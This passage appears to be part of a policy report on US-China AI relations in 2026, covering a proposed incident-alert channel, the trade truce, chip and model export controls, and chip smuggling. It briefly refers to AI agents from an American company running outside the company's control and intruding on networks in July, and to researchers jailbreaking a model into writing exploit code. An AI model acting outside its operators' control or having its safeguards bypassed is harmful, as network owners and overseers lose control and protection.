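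Companies have reasons to delay reporting incidents, including concerns about lawsuits, customers and regulators, so a channel between governments depends on domestic rules that make them report quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher on AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked private-sector involvement. American negotiators seem to have recognized this problem. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the negotiators planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. Neither government's text from the September summit includes this proposal.

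### How fast must a warning come?

US and Chinese security experts have proposed a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, as well as human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The experts believe that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Their judgement appears in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report on an unofficial dialogue whose work helps inform official discussions.

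Few incidents would require an immediate response. A warning that criminals have learned to misuse a certain kind of model is still useful a week later, and engineers need time to make it accurate. The two governments could therefore separate the first alert from the technical report. An official would send a brief alert within minutes or hours, which could be corrected later, and the technical report would follow over days.

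The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent for the first alert. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. It carried written messages by teleprinter. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean, where Soviet ships were also operating. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to inform the proper parties.

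The Soviets were likely to see the event for themselves, and Johnson explained it before they had to guess what it meant. An alert about runaway agents could do the same. But Johnson knew his pilots' orders, while an American official in the first hour of an incident like the one in July might not know where all the agents were or what they would do next.

### Which offices would it connect?

Governments have built several kinds of crisis line, which differ mainly in who sits at each end.

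| Line | In use since | Who communicates | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | 1963 | National leaders | Written messages in a crisis |
| US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1988 | Duty officers, at all hours | Standard notices, such as of missile launches |
| US-China presidential line | 1998 | National leaders | Conversations |
| US-China defence telephone link | 2008 | Senior defence officials | Conversations, usually by appointment |

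Al-Sayed writes that people often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, as a model for a channel between adversaries, and suggests that Trump and Xi could follow it if they avoid its limitations. Its great advantage for AI is that duty officers can send a standard notice without first arranging a conversation between leaders. One limitation is that the officers rely on arms control agreements to specify what to report, and no such agreement exists for AI. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the US election. Moscow received the warning but was not obliged to act on it.

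The record of direct lines between the United States and China is worse. In May 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Bill Clinton for a week. In April 2001, after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, American diplomats tried for hours to get an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

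Better equipment would not have helped much in those cases. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese officials probably had no instructions yet and did not want to speak without them, and in 2023 they refused the call as a protest. Other important calls have gone through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming.

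A notification system partly avoids the problem of unanswered calls, because a written alert can be useful even if nobody replies. But the alert has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used for nuclear commands. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

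The same could happen with AI. Trade negotiators agreed on the channel, but a message sent overnight to a treasury or commerce ministry might not reach the engineers who defend computer networks, let alone the military officers who would have to interpret an intrusion. Each side would do better with a duty office connected directly to both groups. For an incident like the one in July, the American office would also need contacts at the AI companies whom it could call at night.

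### What would an alert contain, and what should the receiver do?

An alert must contain enough detail for the receiver to recognise the incident, but adding detail can reveal sensitive information. A full report on the July intrusion would have described weaknesses in the defences of two American companies and might have helped someone repeat the intrusion. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

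A first alert in July could have been short. US officials might have told China that agents running on an American company's models were active outside the company's control, that the US government had not ordered this, whether the company had stopped them, and whom to call. If officials had reason to think that the agents had reached Chinese systems, they would also have had to help China identify them. They could have done all this without sharing model weights or explaining how the agents got in.

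The receiver would first have to acknowledge the message and pass it on. Chinese network defenders could then look for the agents and compare what they found with the American description. The hardest thing to agree on is whether a Chinese agency already dealing with an intrusion should hold off retaliating because of an American alert. The agency could not take the message on trust, because a government that had launched an attack might send the same one. But the alert would give it specific claims to check, and a reason to spend an hour checking them before deciding whether to retaliate.

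### Would either side use it?

A telephone line usually fails because nobody answers, but a notification system is more likely to fail because a government doesn't report the incident. The clearest example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which the Soviet government acknowledged more than two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. AI incidents usually leave no similar physical evidence that other countries can detect. A government that reports one also reveals to its main rival that a leading company has lost control of its product, and perhaps how far ahead that product is.

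Mistrust makes this worse. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the United States proposed the channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the charge "groundless". Lim and Kok report this exchange and quote George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, as saying that the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Export controls could add to the mistrust. Officials who suspect each other of theft are likely to search an alert for what it reveals and to question why it was sent.

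Sun, by contrast, argues that the mechanism does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. The Cold War supports him on this, since Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline only months after coming close to nuclear war. It offers less support on candour, because the hotline let leaders choose what to explain and did not require them to disclose failures the other side had missed.

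False alarms are a less dramatic problem but could do as much harm. If officials report every suspicious agent, their counterparts will soon stop reading the messages carefully, but waiting for certainty may make the alert too late. A mistaken warning could also cause the panic that the channel should prevent, for example if one government wrongly told the other that an AI system had entered a military network. It would help to label alerts by confidence as well as severity and to make them easy to withdraw.

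That is a reason to use the channel often, on small matters. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who talk regularly learn whom to call, how long the other side takes to reply and which words translate badly. They could rehearse with an invented incident or an old one, such as the July intrusion, about which much is already public, and a false alarm during a drill would do little harm.

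Practice cannot remove the motive to hide a weakness, but that motive is stronger in some cases than in others. When one country's AI agents have entered the other's networks, the first country's government has a selfish reason to speak up, because the other side may find the agents and conclude that it is under attack. When a company discovers and contains a dangerous failure in its own laboratory, silence is safer for everyone there, even though a warning might help a foreign company avoid the same failure. The channel is therefore much more likely to produce warnings about incidents that have crossed a border than about near misses at home. Harjani told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up such a mechanism, but doubted that they would use it effectively and expected little change in the competition between them.

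## Was the trade truce breaking down?

The trade officials who agreed on the incident channel had also just extended a truce in their countries' trade war. China published its draft about three weeks later. That day, *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (Cabral, 2026), a report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, linked the draft to the truce in the rest of its headline, "as US trade truce frays". The truce covers only some of the two governments' actions affecting each other's trade, which makes this claim harder to test.

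### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

In May 2025 the United States and China cut tariffs that both had raised above 100 percent, and in August they extended those cuts to November. They had agreed on much less about export controls, and a new export control nearly ended the truce.

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued what became known as the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any firm at least half-owned by companies on the department's Entity List. Foreign companies on the list may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. Until then, the restrictions generally did not reach a listed company's subsidiary unless it was listed too, so the company could keep buying through an unlisted one. The rule added holdings together, so it covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. Exporters had to find out for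 themselves who owned their customers.

China's commerce ministry followed on 9 October with wider controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use them in strong magnets for car motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The ministry had required export licences for seven of the metals since April 2025. It now added five more and extended the rules to trade between other countries. A foreign factory would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review applications involving the most advanced chips or AI with possible military uses case by case. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

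Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng negotiated a settlement in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi approved it in Busan on 30 October. The deal suspends both the Affiliates Rule and the 9 October package for a year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments also suspended some of their tariffs and the fees they had begun charging each other's ships.

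| | Suspended for one year | Left in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule; a 24 percent tariff; port fees on Chinese ships | Chip controls; the Entity List itself; additional tariffs of 20 percent |
| China | Controls of 9 October 2025; a 24 percent tariff; port fees on US ships | Rare-earth licensing from April 2025; an additional tariff of 10 percent |

China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

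The truce's published terms name particular measures and contain no general promise to refrain from new ones, so on a strict reading the draft did not break it. The draft would amend the technology catalogue, which the Kuala Lumpur deal did not cover, and the rare-earth controls of October 2025 would stay suspended. But the Affiliates Rule did not strictly break the tariff truce of summer 2025 either, and eleven days after the rule Trump was threatening a 100 percent tariff. How each government reacted to the other's new restrictions in 2026 is a better test of whether the truce was breaking down.

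### An extension of two months

Early in 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had imposed on China. In March the administration opened two investigations to restore the old rates under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against trade practices the US government considers unfair. China Briefing's *US-China Relations in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026), a timeline for businesses, reports that Bessent said in May he believed China would accept the restored tariffs "as long as they don't go higher". The Chinese commerce ministry took nearly the same position, asking that US tariffs not exceed the level agreed at Busan. Both governments were evidently willing to repair the truce after the ruling.

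The two governments disagreed about how soon to extend the truce. The ministry called an extension "in the common interest of both countries" in the same month that Bessent said he was "not in a rush". On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, he announced a two-month extension, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said the negotiators had met to see whether they could "do a bigger deal" instead of a series of small ones. Experts at the Asia Society, a US institute, called the truce fragile, and The Star's *No happy ending yet* (2026) described Washington as testing Beijing with a short extension.

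China publicly welcomed the extension, saying it would create space to advance the talks, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). But two months is very little time for companies, and China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called the clarity for businesses "short-lived". An importer who orders goods from a Chinese factory in November may not know what tariff will apply when they arrive.

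According to a list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published after the summit, Trump and Xi endorsed a Board of Trade and a reciprocal tariff cut on $30 billion of goods, as well as the extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes, and instructed officials to implement all three. The Board of Trade, planned since the May summit, is a standing forum where officials from both countries negotiate on trade.

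Under the tariff cut, each country will lower tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. More than 90 percent of the products covered will return to most-favoured-nation rates, the ordinary rates charged to most trading partners, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on tariff cuts, trade, investment* (2026). In 2024, the last year before the trade war resumed, the United States bought about $440 billion of goods from China and sold it about $143 billion. The cut covers about 7 percent of those imports and about a fifth of those exports. It matters to American farmers, whose products feature heavily among the goods on which China will lower tariffs, but it leaves most tariffs unchanged.

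Mark Lambert, a retired US diplomat who worked on China at the State Department, saw few tangible breakthroughs in the visit, according to Stanford FSI's *Trump-Xi State Visit Kept the Bilateral Truce Alive* (2026). He still thought it was good that the two leaders were talking, and he warned against scoring the summit as a win or loss for either.

### The case that it was fraying

China listed US companies for restrictions in June 2026 and again in August, when it also introduced controls related to drones. In September, the United States accused six Chinese firms of copying US models. Bessent also complained that month that China was on course to buy the promised soybeans but was falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products.

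The farm complaint may rest on a misunderstanding or a convenient ambiguity. In May the White House announced that China would buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year from 2026 to 2028. China's commerce ministry confirmed an agreement to expand farm trade but did not confirm that commitment, China Briefing noted. If Bessent meant this pledge, he was criticising China for missing a target it had not publicly accepted.

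Rare earths were a more serious problem. In November shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report. The truce left the April 2025 licensing system in force, so Chinese officials can slow those shipments and leave American manufacturers short of magnets without reviving any of the rules they agreed to suspend.

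China's listings and drone controls came before 23 September, and the two governments extended the truce anyway. These measures are better evidence that the truce could withstand friction than that it was breaking down.

Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thought the draft showed how fragile the truce was. She also warned that the United States might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own because China was tightening its control over strategic exports, according to a summary of Cabral's article by China Money Network (2026). The warning is more useful than the word "fragile" because it can turn out wrong, while "fragile" could describe a truce that collapses or one that survives for years.

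The events of 2025 supported Cutler's view, but the draft gave American officials less reason to retaliate than the rare-earth package had. A car factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop work within weeks. By contrast, few American companies are likely to depend on a licence to install an unpublished Chinese model, and those that use one through an API would not lose access.

### After 16 October

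US officials are not known to have commented publicly on the draft, and no later US measure is known to be a response to it.

On 25 October, nine days after China's draft, Stan (2026) reported in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that the US Treasury was moving to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. A law Congress passed in December 2025 had already required the Treasury to write outbound investment rules, and officials could hardly have drawn up a complicated regulation in nine days. Bessent's stated aim was to stop adversaries from using American money to develop critical technologies, which has little to do with China's exports.

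On 9 November, a day before its suspension of tariffs was due to lapse, China extended it, AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported. China's leaders could have ended the truce by letting the suspension lapse. China would keep its 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended until 10 January and continue to charge its 10 percent tariff, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Four days after the extension, officials held the first formal meeting of the Board of Trade by video, Ng reported.

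The truce faced a harder test on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, and Beijing vowed to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The tighter controls took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

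In 2025, China's rare-earth controls came ten days after the Affiliates Rule. This time, Xi greeted Trump at the airport two days after the new rule came out, and by early December no Chinese countermeasure to it was publicly known. The rule does not bear out Cutler's prediction either. AsiaOne links the administration's tougher line on chips to a scandal at Nvidia and does not mention the draft.

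Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official now at a think tank in Beijing, told Reuters that the Chinese regard "these noises as a natural part of the relationship". He also said that China has learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once and will do it "step by step". If he is right, China is buying farm goods and shipping rare earths slowly to keep something in reserve in case Washington takes a harder line. The slow pace would then be compatible with a truce that China wants to keep, though American officials have reason to resent it.

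The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the truce. Rogers Pay, a director at the consultancy Trivium China, still thought keeping relations in a "holding pattern" so soon after the US midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal was a significant step for the leaders. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute on China at a Taiwanese university, thought the delay served Xi, whose goal, he said, was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". They disagree about who benefits, but both describe a truce that is still in effect.

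A week later, the US Trade Representative's office proposed additional tariffs on 14 economies, including China, for "overcapacity", meaning that their factories produce more than the market can absorb. This was the first of the two Section 301 cases to reach a result. China's commerce ministry said on 26 November that it firmly opposed the tariffs and reserved the right to respond. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reported that, at the same briefing, the ministry's spokesperson noted that the United States had exempted the goods in the $30 billion arrangement and asked it to complete its internal procedures quickly so that the cuts could begin.

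The ministry's protest is less alarming because in May it objected only to tariffs above the Busan level. If the two Section 301 cases together only restore the old total, China will probably complain but keep to the truce. A higher total would break the understanding both sides have relied on since the court decision, and would give China a much better reason to retaliate than the new chip rule did.

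The latest known exchange concerned a joint advisory that the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative's office issued on 30 November, warning businesses about certain laws and regulations that China had introduced during the year. The advisory may be the closest thing to an official American reaction to the draft, since the interim registration is one of the rules that China introduced in 2026. But the Chinese report of the exchange does not name the laws, so the advisory may not refer to the registration.

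China's commerce ministry replied on 1 December that the advisory smeared the country, according to People's Daily's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). It said US export controls, market restrictions and sanctions "run counter to the important consensus" between Trump and Xi. But the ministry did not threaten to withdraw from the truce, and officials from the two countries had held the first meeting of their farm trade working group only days before.

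### Strained but holding

In early December 2026 the truce was strained but holding. Neither government is known to have revived a measure that it suspended in 2025, and China renewed its part of the truce after publishing the draft. Both governments introduced restrictions that might have restarted the chain of retaliation that made autumn 2025 dangerous, but it did not start again. "Fraying" fairly described the mood in October, but the truce held over the next seven weeks.

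Those seven weeks are a short test of the truce, though it has become more stable than the wider US-China relationship. Its main new benefit, the $30 billion tariff cut, had not taken effect by late November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists that unfinished deal among the challenges ahead, along with the chip curbs and Washington's changing politics. A new Congress takes office on 3 January, and in November a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status.

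The truce itself expires a week after that. AsiaOne reported that an extension was expected to wait until the leaders' December meeting in Miami. If the leaders don't agree on an extension, the suspensions will lapse on 10 January, and the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls could come back without either government writing a new rule.

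## What does the United States restrict?

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, to the memory those chips need and to the machines that make both. These controls date from October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened them again in November 2026. Washington has also tried twice to control AI models. It first issued a general rule, which it withdrew before companies had to comply, and then an order against one American company, which it lifted after 18 days.

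### The October 2022 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, published the first rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a scale of processing performance. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

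The bureau now calls that scale total processing performance, or TPP. Chips for AI spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and the score combines how fast a chip does this with how precise the numbers are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers usually count these operations separately when they advertise speed, so the score is usually the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

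The thresholds were evidently set to cover the A100, a chip then sold by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The same rule restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, where other leading equipment makers are based, adopted similar controls in 2023. Without these limits, a ban on selling chips to China would mostly have created a market for Chinese-made chips.

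### Nvidia's reduced chips

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two substitutes, the A800 and H800. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so they met only one of the two conditions for restriction and needed no licence. The slower connection matters when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

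On 17 October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and restricted any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also restricted chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The density test keeps a company from escaping the rule by splitting the same computing power across more small chips. A lower tier of controls covered some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for those of modest density. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

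Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370. It is a poor chip for training, but its memory, which TPP does not measure, is faster than the H100's, and this makes it good at running trained models.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
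| H800 | about 15,800 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Licence possible since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Barred |

### Memory

The bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside a processor. A processor running a large model has to fetch the model's weights over and over, and slow memory leaves it idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM.

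The new rule required a licence to send China HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It also applied to HBM made in South Korea, because manufacturers there use American technology. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor that the chip thresholds allowed, so the H20 kept its fast memory. It mainly hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed separate stacks for their own processors.

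### The H200 and its sales

In 2025 the Trump administration began to treat chip sales as negotiable. In April it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

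The bureau put this into a rule on 13 January 2026. Officials now consider each licence application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. It therefore qualifies for this review, although its TPP is 3.3 times the threshold above which a chip needs a licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

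Under the rule, an exporter must show that American customers are not facing shortages, and may ship China no more than half the volume of a product that it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and buyers must have procedures to prevent military use. Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

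Chinese officials held back sales that Washington had allowed. They discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, partly to help domestic chipmakers, and also held up imports of the H200. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had earned nothing from the small quantities of H200s Washington had approved for Chinese customers, and that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. The number that have arrived since then is uncertain.

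US policy has also wavered. A May 2026 memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). In June the administration held off adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had already approved adding them. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In November it tightened the chip controls with a new rule on the eve of a summit. It is uncertain whether that rule left the licensed path for the H200 unchanged.

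### The first attempt to control models

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it concerned how many chips each country could buy, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, a figure that also appears in China's draft. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and about 18 allied countries.

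The control exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. The second exemption meant that the control would loosen as open models improved, since restricting a closed model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended allies whose purchases it limited.

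### The order against Anthropic

The second attempt was faster and much less orderly. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls on both.

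Anthropic read Lutnick's letter as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Reuters saw a copy and reported that the letter required a licence for exports and for transfers to foreign nationals in the United States, in a report carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A later letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also describes the measure as a licence requirement and mentions "deemed exports", the US legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

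The two descriptions are consistent. The government had imposed a worldwide licence requirement, which amounted to a ban on foreign users because Anthropic had no licences. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. An official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get around its safeguards) and after the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes no one from Anthropic on that point. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Both sources were anonymous,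 and their accounts are hard to reconcile.

In Anthropic's more detailed account of the jailbreak, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5, not Mythos 5, to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it ran the same tests on other models, and several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

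The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 law, which Commerce had never used, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters. Other experts pointed out that customers use such models remotely and that export regulations do not control remote access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the law's notice procedure and whether other available models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

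The Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the controls.

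No general US rule is known to have required a licence for exporting a model since then. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access. Informal pressure can also restrict access to a model. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without any export control. Some European lawmakers concluded from the Anthropic episode that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology their countries depend on.

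### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model drew wide attention for its coding and reasoning. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it with American help it had no right to.

He claimed that Moonshot had "distilled" Fable 5, meaning that it had used the model's answers to train its own. In his post, which the Washington Examiner quoted in *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training.

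Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 came out. That was too short for Fable's answers to have shaped most of K3's training, though a developer could have added some in the last stages. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers stressed the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

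There is better evidence that Moonshot trained on output from Anthropic's older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had accused the company of extracting 3.4 million outputs and said it had traced the activity to senior Moonshot staff. According to *Moonshot, Revisited*, in the newsletter aiunderheaven, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 after its release and concluded that its training data included output from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. Kratsios may therefore have been right that Moonshot trained on output from Anthropic's models but wrong about which model it used.

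Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment when the accusation came out and is not known to have given a detailed public answer. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between the releases of the American and Chinese models. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The countercharge does not clear Moonshot, but it makes distillation look more like a common industry practice than a specifically Chinese one.

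The claim about chips raises a different legal question. A Chinese company that bought GB300 servers anywhere in the world would need a licence and would not get one. But renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was generally legal in July because remote use is not an export, the same point that troubled lawyers in the Anthropic case. The 16 November rule was aimed at this gap.

### Smuggling

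Chinese companies also get restricted chips through smugglers, who typically buy servers through a company in a third country and send them on to China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips that get through. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

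Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators also asked Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe the former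 executive had such ties and that he had shared no sensitive information.

Ten days before the hearing, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting chips. The rule does not state that any of them did so, as the blog Bot Mutiny pointed out in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Officials will normally refuse to license sales to the listed firms. Although Commerce can list a company quickly, a smuggler can register a new one faster.

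At the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, partly blamed the government and asked why it had let Huang put profits ahead of national security, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Congress is considering further controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, so that an exporter could notice if a server sold to Malaysia turned up in Shanghai.

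### What the controls have done

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China hosted 15 percent. Its data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, so the true gap could be smaller. American companies had more money to spend and would probably have been ahead even without controls.

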